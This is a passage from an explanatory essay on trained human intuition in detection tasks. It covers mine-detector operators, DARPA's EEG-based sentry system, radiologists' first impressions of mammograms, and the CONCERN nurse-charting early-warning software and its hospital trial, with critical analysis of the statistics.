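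The benefit of telling mines from scrap is harder to judge. At 20 minutes per item, digging up the scrap would have taken 319 hours with the metal detector, but only 61 if deminers dug up only what the experienced operators called mines. After subtracting the extra time these operators spent searching, the saving would have been about 254 hours. But they also mistook about 25 mines for scrap, one for every ten hours saved, and the trainees mistook about 50. An army that has to cross a field quickly might accept missing some mines to save time, but a farmer who will plough the field afterwards would surely prefer the deminers to dig up every signal, which would mean removing almost as much scrap as with the metal detector.

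According to *New Training Tools* (Hartmen, Carhoun and Herman, 2004), radar also makes the way the operator moves the detector much more important. The operator must keep the head level and within two inches of the ground, move it at between 1 and 3.6 feet per second, and overlap each pass with the last by a third of the head's width. If the head is too high or moves too fast, it can pass directly over a mine without making a sound. Before sweeping, the operator must also complete a ten-step start-up and calibration procedure.

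### Certified, but unsure of the radar

In 2003, a few months after deployment began, evaluators tested AN/PSS-14 operators in Afghanistan. Most had poor technique after a month or more without using the detector, and the hit rate was 73.6%. Refresher training raised it to 98.6%. The operators' supervisors had not noticed the problem, because many of these supervisors did not know the correct technique themselves.

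The Army wanted to know whether its 40-hour course was longer than necessary, so Schweitzer and colleagues followed 18 trainees through it in Missouri. They found that the course did not teach the radar properly. A typical trainee spent 8.7 hours of the week searching lanes and more than 11 hours at lunch, on breaks or waiting. The course included a demonstration of 15 to 20 minutes, but no separate exercise, on mapping the two signals around an object, the central skill that Staszewski had identified.

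Trainees got faster at investigating objects with the metal sensor but improved much less with the radar. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that each object they marked was a mine. For objects that were actually scrap, the average rating stayed around 3 all week. Nobody had specified the right speed for the radar sweep, so instructors demonstrated it at widely different speeds. Swinging the detector too fast or too wide could produce beeps over scrap. Some trainees asked what was wrong with the system. Others stopped using the radar and treated the AN/PSS-14 as an ordinary metal detector, even in the certification test.

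Trainees could still pass because the test had no limit on time or false alarms. It required them to find all nine mines in a lane, with a second attempt in another lane if they failed. One trainee placed 63 markers and passed. The detection figures are also unreliable because instructors sometimes took the detector and placed markers for a trainee, and they often scored the results by eye, from several feet away, in about four seconds.

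The trainees also got little of the feedback that had helped Staszewski's soldiers. They were told about the mines they had missed, but not whether each object they had marked was a mine or scrap, so they could not connect the sounds with what was in the ground.

### Forgetting within a month

Hancock measured how quickly new operators lost the skill. He trained young men recruited from colleges, high schools and National Guard units, then tested them again after one, two or three months without practice. The results cover 48 people and exclude four others who did very badly in the first test and, according to the trainers' notes, had little commitment to the research.

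| Interval | People | Mines found after training | Mines found at retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 | 94% | 88% |
| 60 days | 19 | 98% | 84% |
| 90 days | 14 | 91% | 83% |

The overall decline was statistically significant, but the differences between the three intervals were not. The figures probably understate how much a soldier would forget, because everyone had half an hour of refresher training before the retest, instructors corrected any start-up errors, and the test used the same lane as before.

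In most of the new errors, people heard the mine but misjudged its centre and put the marker too far away to count as a detection. These errors rose from an average of 0.29 per lane to 1.06, while the number of mines people missed entirely hardly changed. Detection fell most for low-metal anti-personnel mines next to scrap, and people found only about 67% of these at the retest. A deminer who misplaces the marker will probe the wrong patch of ground, perhaps a few inches from the mine.

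Even straight after training, people mistook about 80% of the scrap for mines. Their test lane contained nine mines and 30 pieces of scrap, so a typical person would mark about 32 objects as mines, of which nine were real, giving a positive predictive value of 28%. Without the radar, someone who marked every signal would have had a value of 24%.

An expert from CyTerra, the detector's manufacturer, searched two of the lanes and found all 18 mines and all 60 pieces of scrap. He correctly identified every mine and all but one piece of scrap. Hancock could not tell whether the trainees did so badly because of the course, their own technique or the limits of the radar. The expert's result makes the radar's limits a less likely explanation, though it comes from one person and two lanes.

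### An intuition that could be taught

In training, mine detection meets the conditions for reliable intuition because the instructor who buried the targets can immediately tell soldiers whether they have found them.

Staszewski also had an advantage over the researchers who worked with Milne, because an operator's movements and the detector's sounds can be recorded, while nobody can watch what happens when Milne recognises a smell. This made it possible to describe the experts' skill as a series of actions and teach it to others. Schweitzer and colleagues mention a similar case from 1987, in which an analysis of how experts tell male from female day-old chicks proved highly effective for training novices.

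Pattern recognition may have been a smaller part of the skill than the word "intuition" suggests. The officer in charge at Fort Polk wrote that there had been no time to teach it in detail, yet the hit rate for M14 copies rose from 17% to 75%. Much of that gain presumably came from moving the detector slowly and close to the ground, so that it made a sound at all. The longer course did better still, but it differed in several ways, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to pattern recognition alone.

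Telling mines from scrap was harder to teach. The CyTerra expert could do it, but most of Hancock's trainees could not. Minkel reported that Staszewski had begun filming accomplished operators again, with more precise cameras, to find the small differences that let them tell the two apart.

### From prepared lanes to minefields

Staszewski's soldiers achieved 97% on the gravel road after practising mainly on hockey pucks. This is the best evidence that training carries over to real mines, but the road was still a test lane, which differs from a minefield in several ways.

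Mines are much rarer in the field than in these trials. The Thai test had 110 mines in 250 square metres, about 750 times the density on the land cleared near the border in 2003. In Missouri, every lane held nine mines, so trainees could probably work out how many to expect. None of the trials tested someone who had dug up hundreds of fragments since the last mine and had begun to expect another fragment.

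Trials also control where the mines are. In Thailand, the researchers placed them away from existing scrap so that a nearby fragment could not produce a lucky hit. This made the scoring fair but removed the combination of a mine and nearby scrap, which Hancock's trainees found hardest. The researchers also placed all mines of the same class at the same depth. However, Doheny and colleagues thought their test was harder than real demining in some respects, because the mines were deeper than usual and there were many types to tell apart.

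Practice targets can also mislead trainees. Hancock had new low-metal targets made for about $60 each, a tenth of the price of the Army's. The new targets produced a stronger radar signal than the Army's, and some of the Army's occasionally produced no signal at all. A stronger signal would encourage trainees, but if it is also stronger than a real mine's, they would be learning an easier task than finding real mines. Hancock recommended comparing the targets with actual mines.

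Lane results are therefore better for comparing detectors or courses than for predicting how many mines a patrol will miss. The 73.6% from Afghanistan is closer to working conditions because it came from deployed soldiers who had gone without practice. But it was also a test result, and nobody knows how many real mines those soldiers had missed.

### What software can take over

The AN/PSS-14 already automates part of the judgement. Its software triggers a beep when a radar reflection is unusual enough, and engineers later added an algorithm to help the operator recognise targets. An AI classifier could go further and label each object as a mine or scrap, the decision that Hancock's trainees handled worst. To be useful, it would have to reject most scrap without also rejecting low-metal mines. Overall accuracy would reveal little about this, so a better measure would be how many mines of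 each type it mislabels as scrap, on ground with a realistic amount of scrap.

A classifier can't make up for a poor search, because it gets no signal if the detector head was too high or missed a strip of ground. Software can also help operators search better. Hartmen and colleagues describe a training system, made by a company that some of them worked for, whose cameras track a coloured ball on the detector 30 times a second. A voice says "too fast", "too high" or "gap" when the operator makes a mistake. Gaps are most common just after an operator has stopped to investigate an object. In the Missouri course, the system broke down so often that each trainee used it for only about four minutes.

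By 2002 an engineer at Carnegie Mellon had begun field-testing a robot that moved a detector the way Staszewski's experts did. A robot or drone that held the sensor steadily would remove the operator's handling errors and keep the operator away from the mines. People would still have to check that it had covered the ground and decide how much scrap to dig up to find one more mine.

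## First impressions: brain signals and half-second looks at images

A deminer can sweep the same spot for several seconds before deciding what is in the ground. Some researchers have instead tried to use the judgement a person forms in the first half-second, before there is time to reason. The US defence research agency DARPA recorded people's brain responses to images flashing past at about ten a second. Radiology researchers asked doctors to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) after a half-second look.

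### A camera, a laptop and an electrode cap

DARPA began the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS) in 2008 for soldiers who watch open ground without drones or advanced radar. Its 2012 press release, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection*, reports a miss rate of 47% or more with binoculars, cameras and portable radars. MIT Technology Review's *Sentry System Combines a Human Brain with Computer Vision* (2012) reports that people detect 47% of dangers, so someone probably confused the share missed with the share detected.

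The system's 120-megapixel video camera sits on a tripod and covers a 120-degree view. Software selects images of anything that might be a threat, including passing birds and swaying branches. A person then views these images in rapid succession while wearing an EEG cap, whose electrodes measure the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. Other software checks the recording for a response called the *P300* and counts any image that produced one as a detection.

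The P300 is a rise in voltage that typically comes 250 to 500 milliseconds after a person sees a rare item among common ones. Trumbo, Matzen and colleagues explain in *Through A Scanner Quickly* that it appears only if the task makes people pay attention to the images and categorise them. Researchers usually average it over many viewings, because blinks and muscle movements can obscure it. A sentry system has only one viewing, so its software has to combine the signals from many electrodes.

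*Spectral Transfer Learning Using Information Geometry for a User-Independent Brain-Computer Interface* (Waytowich, Lawhern and colleagues, 2016), which reused data from the programme, describes half-second clips of five frames each. People were therefore judging two clips a second and could see whether anything in them moved, which made the task easier than "ten images a second" suggests.

An earlier project had used the same principle with image analysts. *NIA Phase I Report* describes a search for "flickers of recognition" in their EEG when a plane or helipad flashed by. The system coloured a map by how likely each area was to contain a target, and the analyst could zoom in on the promising parts.

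### From 810 false alarms an hour to five

In DARPA's tests, the camera and software alone produced 810 false alarms an hour. Adding the person with the cap cut this to five, and the whole system recognised 91% of targets. MIT Technology Review reports percentages of 35% without the person and 0.2% with them, which match the false alarms divided by DARPA's total of 2,304 "target events" an hour.

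Strictly, a false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, but the release doesn't give the number of harmless events. In the data that Waytowich and colleagues reused, one clip in ten showed a target. If one in ten of the 2,304 events was also a target, about 2,074 were harmless, and the false-alarm rates were 39% and 0.24%. The system would have found 210 of the 230 targets, and 98% of its alarms would have been real.

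A real sentry post might see one intruder a day. If harmless events were as common there as in the tests, the system would raise 120 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. A soldier could still check them all, because they would average about five an hour. The software alone would raise more than 19,000 false alarms a day.

Both the software and the person must flag an event, so the person can reject targets the software found but can't add any it missed. DARPA did not publish the software's own hit rate, so we can't tell how many real targets the person dismissed. Adding a commercial radar raised detection to 100%, but the count of five false alarms comes from tests without the radar. A radar that can raise its own alarms would probably add more false alarms.

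DARPA lists field tests in Arizona, Hawaii and California, but according to MIT Technology Review, participants reviewed recorded footage from desert and rainforest test sites. If targets appeared as often as in the reused data, viewers never had to wait long for one, and staying attentive through a night when nothing happens would be much harder.

### Would a button work as well?

DARPA justified the cap by arguing that the brain can register a movement or an unexpected object before the person is aware of it. If so, the cap should catch targets that its wearer would not report, but the available experiments give little support for this.

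In *Progress Toward Adaptive Integration and Optimization of Automated and Neural Processing Systems* (2014), Ries, Gibson and colleagues showed 13 people scenes from a video game at five images a second. The participants pressed a button whenever they saw a soldier with a gun, while a classifier scored their EEG. The classifier's average AUC (area under the curve that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate) was 0.875. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen target gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless image, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The EEG scores were most accurate for the people who did best with the button. Soldiers whom few people noticed also produced weaker and often later brain responses.

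Trumbo and colleagues found a similar result with airport screeners. They showed 12 screeners bursts of 50 X-ray fragments, at ten fragments a second, and asked after each burst whether it had contained a threat. One type of weapon had a typical appearance, while the other type varied in appearance.

| | Seen from above | Seen from the side |
|---|---|---|
| Typical-looking weapon: hit rate | 98% | 65% |
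| Variable-looking weapon: hit rate | 39% | 32% |
| No weapon: false-alarm rate | 25% | 28% |

Screeners were hardly better than chance at detecting the variable weapon from the side, and it produced no measurable P300, although the typical weapon did. The US Transportation Security Administration had rated these bags as the easy ones. Neither experiment rules out an occasional brain response to something unnoticed, but the evidence suggests that the P300 mostly depends on noticing the target.

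The cap's clearer advantage is timing. At five images a second, a button press comes about half a second after the target, by which time two or three more images have appeared. Ries and colleagues had to estimate which image each press referred to. An EEG response can be matched to an image more precisely because its delay is better known. But a system with a button could replay the last second of images. DARPA's release doesn't compare the cap with a button, even though the participants in the reused data pressed one throughout.

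### Faster search, with a perfect filter

Ries and colleagues also tested whether the method saves time. In a simulated patrol, the vehicle stopped at each junction and its commander looked for an armed person. At half the junctions, the commander steered a camera by joystick. At the others, the commander watched a rapid series of images, and the system then displayed the three images that had produced the strongest brain responses for confirmation.

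Fourteen people who saw five images a second found the target in an average of 14 seconds, compared with 38 seconds using a joystick. Their accuracy was 85% with the rapid images and 80% with the joystick, a difference that was not statistically significant. Five people who saw only two images a second saved no time.

The rapid images had an unfair advantage, though, because the researchers selected them by hand and made sure the target was among them. They had considered a standard algorithm that picks out eye-catching parts of a scene, but it tended to miss targets that were camouflaged or half hidden. When software selects the images, the person never sees a target that the software misses.

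A vehicle commander also has other things to do. When people watched two image streams at once, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.69. When they watched one stream while doing a simple map task, the EEG results stayed about as good, but their hit rate on the map task fell from 91% to 87%.

The order of the images also matters. In *Optimal Rapid Serial Visual Presentation (RSVP) Spacing and Fusion*, a patent for DARPA-funded work, Khosla, Keegan and Martin (2016) warn that targets shown too close together may not evoke a detectable P300. Their system puts images that are unlikely to contain a target between the likely ones. It can also remove images that the software has already classified with high confidence, a kind of triage that researchers also tried with olive oil.

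### Brain signals that differ from person to person

A classifier trained on one person's EEG often works badly on another's, and even one person's signals change between sessions, so users usually have to complete a calibration session first. Waytowich and colleagues tried to avoid this by combining classifiers trained on 31 other people. Their method estimates how accurate each classifier is for the new user from how the classifiers' outputs vary together. It performed better than other methods that need no calibration, and better than calibrating on the user when there was little calibration data.

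Another way to deal with noisy signals is to combine them from several viewers. In one experiment by Ries and colleagues, five people saw the same targets from different angles. Combining their signals raised the AUC from an individual average of 0.887 to 0.991, but an army would need five people to do one sentry's job.

Researchers are still working on these problems. *CSSSTN* (2025) transfers classifiers between people, using street images in which the target is a pedestrian. *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI* (2025) aims to let a system move to a new search without recalibration, for example from planes in satellite images to cars filmed by a drone. *Exploring EEG and Eye Movement Fusion for Multi-Class Target RSVP-BCI* (2025) adds eye tracking to separate targets that look alike, such as civil and non-civil aircraft. In *Spatio-Temporal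 Progressive Attention Model for EEG Classification* (2025), 20 people aged 19 to 25 viewed infrared images of small objects at five images a second. The P300 is well established, and it appears again in *EEGFaceSem* (2026), where participants only made a mental note of faces that matched a description.

In these four 2025 experiments, roughly 4% to 9% of the images were targets. That suits the method, since *Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting* reports that targets must make up around 10% or less of the images to evoke a P300. But participants still knew that a target would appear every few seconds.

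Better computer vision may have removed much of the reason for the cap. In 2012 the person mainly helped by rejecting birds and branches that the software had mistaken for threats. A current detector would presumably make far fewer of those mistakes, though only a new test on the same footage could show how many would remain. People might still be needed for threats that nobody has trained the software to recognise, but the screeners' results suggest that the P300 is least reliable for objects without a typical appearance.

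DARPA announced in 2012 that the technology was moving to the Army's Night Vision Lab. It is unclear whether soldiers ever used it, but its data stayed in use, as Waytowich and colleagues' study shows.

### The "gist" of a mammogram

Radiologists often report that an image seems abnormal before they have found anything specific in it. Researchers call this impression the *gist*, and it is an intuition in the sense used earlier. Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured it by showing radiologists a pair of mammograms, one of each breast, for a quarter of a second to two seconds. Half a second is long enough to form an overall impression but too short to inspect separate areas.

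According to *Finding cancer in mammograms*, radiologists did better than chance at telling normal mammograms from abnormal ones, with a *d′* (pronounced "d-prime") of about 0.7 after a quarter of a second, rising to about 1 after two seconds. *d′* measures how far apart a person's impressions of normal and abnormal images are, in standard deviations, and 0 means guessing. But when radiologists had to mark the abnormality on a blank outline after a half-second look, they did no better than chance.

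They could apparently tell that something was wrong without knowing where, perhaps because they respond to the texture of the whole breast. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, tested this with 23 radiologists and earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer. The radiologists beat chance even on images with no visible sign of the disease. In other experiments, radiologists also beat chance when they saw only the healthy breast of women with cancer in the other breast.

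But a glimpse can also provide information about location. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* found that nodules in radiographs shown for 200 milliseconds drew radiologists' attention, even when the nodules were irrelevant to the task. There may well be two kinds of first impression, one that directs the eyes to a suspicious spot and one that reflects the whole image.

In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, radiologists did about as well with unlimited time as with half a second, so the short exposure is not essential. People without medical training did no better than chance in either condition. The skill therefore has to be learned, as Kahneman and Klein would expect.

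### Adding the impression to a careful reading

If the gist gives radiologists different information from a careful reading, combining the two should help. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021), in *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, tested this with 19 radiologists and 60 cases, 19 of them cancers. All the cases were difficult, since one of the two original radiologists had got each one wrong. The 19 radiologists first saw each case for half a second and rated it from 0 to 100. Later they read the same cases normally and graded them from 1 to 5, without knowing they had seen them before.

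A radiologist's first impression had almost no correlation with the later grade among the cancers (0.01) and a weak correlation among the normal cases (0.24). The researchers combined the two scores by multiplying them.

In a second experiment, 53 radiologists looked at 80 other cases for half a second each and gave their impressions. The cases were 20 cancers, 20 normal cases and 40 with harmless abnormalities. Software combined these impressions with the score from an AI tool. The researchers tested the software by cross-validation, leaving out one case at a time.

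| AUC | Impression alone | Detailed reading or AI alone | Combined | Average gain from one radiologist's impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed human reading (scores averaged over 19 radiologists) | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 3.0% |
| AI tool (impressions averaged over 53 radiologists) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 2.9% |

The large rise in the AI's AUC, from 0.79 to 0.88, required averaging the impressions of 53 radiologists. Adding one radiologist's impression would typically raise the AUC to about 0.81. Individual results ranged from a fall of 6% to a gain of 14%, and only 34 of the 53 radiologists improved the AI's performance. Even the rise to 0.88 is uncertain because the study included only 20 cancers.

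The gain over detailed human reading may be slightly exaggerated. Readers used a scale with only five grades, so two cases with the same grade could not be ranked. Gandomkar and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the detailed readings look a little worse than they were. With a finer scale, the first impression would have added less.

### A signal that changes from one day to the next

*Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* shows why one person's impression helps so little. Thirty-nine radiologists rated the same images twice, after viewing them for half a second each time. Only 13 agreed with their own earlier ratings well enough to score 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and none reached 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability. Agreement between different radiologists was only 0.31.

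Averaging can extract a steady signal from such noisy ratings. If agreement between single readers is $r$ and their errors are independent, the reliability of the average of $k$ readers is

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r$ = 0.31, the formula gives a repeatability of 0.47 for the average of two readers and 0.96 for the average of 53. A repeatable average can still be wrong, but the difference in repeatability explains why a large group was so much more useful to the AI than one person.

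A clinic could instead look for radiologists with good first impressions. Every radiologist whose half-second AUC was at least 0.635 improved the AI's performance. However, nothing in radiologists' backgrounds, including experience and the number of mammograms they read, predicted who would have good first impressions, so the clinic would have to test each candidate.

The laboratory results also look better than they would in screening because about a quarter to a third of the cases were cancers. Suppose 6 in 1,000 women at a screening clinic have cancer, and a radiologist has a d′ of 1 and no bias towards either answer. That gives a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. The radiologist would flag about four of the six cancers and 307 healthy women, so just over 1% of the alarms would be real, which is too few for a clinic to recall women on that basis.

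Gandomkar and colleagues propose a more modest use. The radiologist would see each mammogram for half a second and rate it, and the rating would raise or lower the AI's threshold for marking suspicious areas. This could reduce false marks, which tire and distract radiologists. But a mistaken impression that an image was normal could also stop the AI from marking a real cancer, and the software would have to be fitted to each radiologist, much as an EEG classifier is fitted to each user.

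A radiologist's first impression could also indicate future risk, because it works to some extent on breasts with no visible lesion. There would be nothing to biopsy, but a woman with a high score might be invited back sooner. The score would need to be reliable for that, and with agreement of 0.31 between radiologists, the timing of her next appointment would depend heavily on which radiologist looked at her images.

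Software may eventually provide the score on its own. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* found that measurements of the whole image could predict radiologists' first impressions of it. A program also gives the same answer every time. But in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, a neural network built to find cancer was worse at separating these "global" cases from normal ones than at recognising visible cancers. The AI tool in the 2021 experiment had a similar limitation because it scanned the image for suspicious patches. A newer system that had also learned from women's earlier mammograms might already use most of what radiologists sense in half a second. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the 2021 experiment with such a system and see whether the radiologists' impressions still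 improved its results.

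## Nurses' worry and automated patient monitoring

A ward nurse sees the same patient many times in a shift, whereas a radiologist's first impression comes from one look at one image. The nurse may start to worry without being able to point to a bad reading. Hospitals let nurses act on this worry by calling a *rapid response team*, a group of clinicians who attend patients whose condition is getting worse. *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) describes worry as the most common criterion for calling one. Researchers led from Columbia University have since built software that infers nurses' worry from how they keep their records. In a trial across 74 hospital units, fewer patients died in units where staff could see its output.

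### How vital signs become an alarm

An early-warning score assigns points to a patient's vital signs and adds them up. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, describe the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), which covers blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. A heart rate between 111 and 129 scores 2 points. If fast breathing adds another 2 and everything else is normal, the total is 4, which means intermediate risk. One more point for low blood pressure would make the risk high. England's National Health Service uses a similar score, NEWS2, which produces many false alarms, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*.

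The points leave out a lot. A pulse that climbs from 112 to 128 still scores 2 points. Nurses often count a missing reading as zero, so a patient nobody has measured can look well. Some emergencies barely change the vital signs. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* gives the example of a patient having a heart attack who scores below 5 on NEWS, the earlier version of the English score. The body can also compensate for a while, for instance by raising the heart rate to maintain blood pressure.

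A nurse may notice signs that aren't recorded as numbers. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed the research and found 37 signs behind nurses' worry, which they sorted into ten groups. Douw's team developed a scoring sheet with nine indicators: breathing, circulation, shivering, mental state, agitation, pain, an unexpected course of recovery, how the patient feels, and the nurse's other observations. Nurses often described being worried before the vital signs changed. But the evidence was retrospective, and a nurse who knows that a patient collapsed may remember the worry as clearer than it was. Douw's team then tested the sheet prospectively on surgical wards and, as Romero-Brufau and colleagues report, concluded that it improved on criteria based on vital signs.

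### Asking nurses how worried they are

Romero-Brufau and colleagues had nurses on four Mayo Clinic wards with 100 beds score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and again whenever it changed. A score of 2 or more meant that the nurse thought the patient was getting worse. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, the nurses flagged 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers who did not know the scores examined each case, and at least two agreed with the nurse in 380 cases, or 77%. Nurses with less than a year's experience were right 68% of the time, compared with 79% for the rest.

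That 77% is a positive predictive value, which is remarkably high for something this rare. The hit rate can't be calculated from the study because the reviewers examined only flagged cases. A deterioration that the nurse missed and that passed without an emergency would not appear in the data.

The study also compared the scores with transfers to intensive care. It reports *likelihood ratios*, the hit rate $h$ divided by the false-alarm rate $f$, which show how far a warning should shift the odds:

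$$\text{odds after the warning} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{h}{f}$$

The ratio was 17.8 for a worry score of 3 or 4, and 40.4 for a score of 4. Using a baseline of 0.15% per day, the paper gives a transfer risk of 2.6% and 5.8%. That baseline looks too low, because there were 76 transfers over roughly 10,400 patient-days, or about 0.7% per day. With a 0.7% baseline, the same ratios would give risks of 12% and 23%. With either baseline, most of the patients that nurses worried about most did not go to intensive care within a day.

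The worry score had an AUC of at least 0.92 for these transfers, higher than most published early-warning scores. That comparison somewhat favors the nurses. They knew the vital signs too, so their worry already included much of what a score uses. They also called a doctor or other senior clinician 98% of the time when their worry rose to 4, and some of those calls must have led to the transfers that the worry "predicted".

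The clinician came to the bedside in only 43% of those cases. Some problems can be handled by phone, but the figure suggests that a nurse's worry doesn't always reach the person who can act on it.

### Inferring worry from the records

Asking for a score every shift adds paperwork. The Columbia-led team used a system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) to try to extract the same information from records nurses already keep. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) explains that hospitals set a minimum number of observations, so a nurse who records more has probably seen something that seemed worth checking.

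CONCERN therefore counts how often nurses record each vital sign, add a comment, write a note, give an as-needed medicine or withhold a scheduled one, with separate counts for usual and unusual times. It does not use the readings themselves. Software also searches the notes for 21 kinds of content, such as chest pain or general concern. If a nurse checked a ward patient's breathing three extra times between midnight and 6 a.m. and found it normal each time, CONCERN's estimate of risk would rise but the MEWS score would not change.

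Two of the strongest signals made sense only after nurses explained them. Breathing rate is the one vital sign staff still measure by hand unless the patient is on a ventilator, so each entry shows that someone was at the bedside. Comments on oxygen saturation often mean that the nurse keeps turning up the oxygen because the patient needs more and more of it to maintain a normal reading.

The trial's protocol, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describes how the system turns the counts into a score. It uses logistic regression, which gives each count $x_i$ a weight $w_i$ and estimates the probability $p$ of deterioration from

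$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

The team chose this method partly because clinicians wanted to see what had produced a score. The patient list shows the result as a colour. The team set the cut-offs so that 2–3% of patients would be red and 20–25% yellow, or about one red patient and six or seven yellow ones on a 30-bed ward. A new patient stays grey for the first 12 hours.

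In hospital records from before the trial, patients rated red had 13 times the *hazard* of those rated green. The hazard is the rate at which patients who have not yet had an event go on to have one. Events were death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, a rapid response call or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. When Rossetti and colleagues put three scores into one model, the hazard ratio for a high score was 6.69 for CONCERN, 1.74 for MEWS and 1.59 for NEWS. CONCERN's ratio may be higher partly because of the cutoffs they chose, since a category that holds only the riskiest 2–3% of patients will have a higher ratio than a broader one. Two of the five events are also staff decisions, so a worried nurse who checks a patient more often and then calls the rapid response team has produced both the prediction and the outcome.

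The same analysis is the source of the often-repeated claim that CONCERN detects deterioration 42 hours earlier. Rossetti and colleagues found that a red CONCERN score 48 hours before an event was about as informative as a high MEWS or NEWS score 6 hours before one. The difference is 42 hours, but nobody showed that the software detected deterioration 42 hours sooner in the typical patient. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* nevertheless lists "nearly two days earlier" among the findings of the later trial.

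### The trial

Rossetti and colleagues published the trial in Nature Medicine in April 2025. They randomised hospital units instead of patients, because clinicians who had seen the colours for one patient would find it hard to ignore them for the next. Clinicians on the intervention units saw the coloured icon in their patient lists and received about half an hour of training, while the other units provided their usual care. Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) reports 33,024 hospital stays in the intervention group and 27,869 in the usual-care group. Liu's summary of the trial on the website JournalFeed gives the confidence intervals.

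| Outcome | Intervention compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (hazard ratio) | 0.64 | 0.53–0.78 |
| Length of stay (rate ratio) | 0.91 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Sepsis (hazard ratio) | 0.93 | 0.86–0.99 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care (hazard ratio) | 1.25 | 1.09–1.43 |

Liu gives 0.96 for sepsis, but Patient Safety Solutions gives 0.93, which fits the interval better and agrees with the 7.5% reduction that Columbia announced. Columbia's 35.6% reduction in the risk of death is relative. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in the intervention group and 0.95% in the usual-care group, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. The intervention group had roughly 180 deaths, compared with about 315 expected at the usual-care rate.

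In a popular account of the result, *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, Casey (2025) says that 12% more patients left hospital alive. This can't be right as stated, because 99% of patients did so with usual care. The figure may describe how quickly patients went home alive, which would reflect the shorter stays.

A one-third drop in deaths is a very large effect for a coloured icon that doesn't interrupt anyone, especially since scores based on vital signs have had mixed results. The trial randomised 74 units rather than 60,893 individual patients, which made it more likely that one group would have sicker patients by chance. To account for this, the protocol included six months of data collection before the start and a statistical model that allows for differences between units. The unadjusted death rates differ by 42%, so the adjustment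 seems to have removed part of the gap. The trial also counted only deaths in hospital, and patients on the intervention units went home sooner, so there was less time in which their deaths would be counted.

In their protocol, Rossetti and colleagues listed unplanned intensive-care transfers among the negative outcomes they hoped to reduce, but transfers rose by a quarter. The explanation given was that staff had recognised danger sooner and moved patients in time. That is plausible given that deaths fell, and earlier transfers would be a likely way for the system to save lives. But some of the extra patients may not have needed intensive care. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher outside the trial team, raises this possibility in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, where she asks whether an early rescue was ever going to be needed. Liu advises hospitals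 to add intensive-care capacity before they install such a system.

The trial also did not compare CONCERN's icon with an identical icon driven by vital signs, so the training and the display may have helped as much as the choice of data. Rossetti and colleagues point out that the nurse usually already knows the patient is at risk. The icon is there to alert everyone else. At the Marshall oil spill, an operator mentioned a feeling that something was wrong only in a phone call to a colleague, which is easier to miss than an icon on a patient list that every doctor on the unit opens.

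### Worry, workload and habit

CONCERN measures what nurses record, which depends on more than how worried they are. Rossetti and colleagues list other influences, including the nurse's experience and patient load, hospital protocols and the design of the record software. If a hospital requires hourly observations after a high vital-sign score, the additional entries reflect the score rather than a nurse's intuition. Gleason adds that charting habits differ between units and between nurses on the same unit, and that the first sign of trouble may come from a relative who runs to fetch the nurse.

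Busy shifts are the most difficult case because nurses with very sick patients may take every reading on time but type them in hours later. The count would then stay low when nurses were most worried. Rossetti and colleagues reply that software can detect readings entered later in batches. That would keep the late entries from distorting the model, but it can't provide a warning at the time.

Whether the signal was pure worry hardly matters for the patients in the trial, as long as it helped staff find those who needed care. It matters more when another hospital installs the system, because a weight that reflects one hospital's protocols may be wrong elsewhere. It also matters if nurses check some groups of patients less often than others with the same illness. The team adjusted the score for demographic differences, and Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, which describes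 the rollout project, includes a plan to look for further bias in the records.

Nurses may also change how they chart once they know a score depends on it. A nurse who can't get a doctor's attention could record a few extra readings to turn the icon yellow. Gleason doesn't see this as a flaw, since the nurse would be showing real worry in a way that gets a response. It would do more damage if everyone on a ward charted more, perhaps because a manager wanted fuller records. Healthy patients' icons would turn yellow, and staff would learn to ignore the colour.

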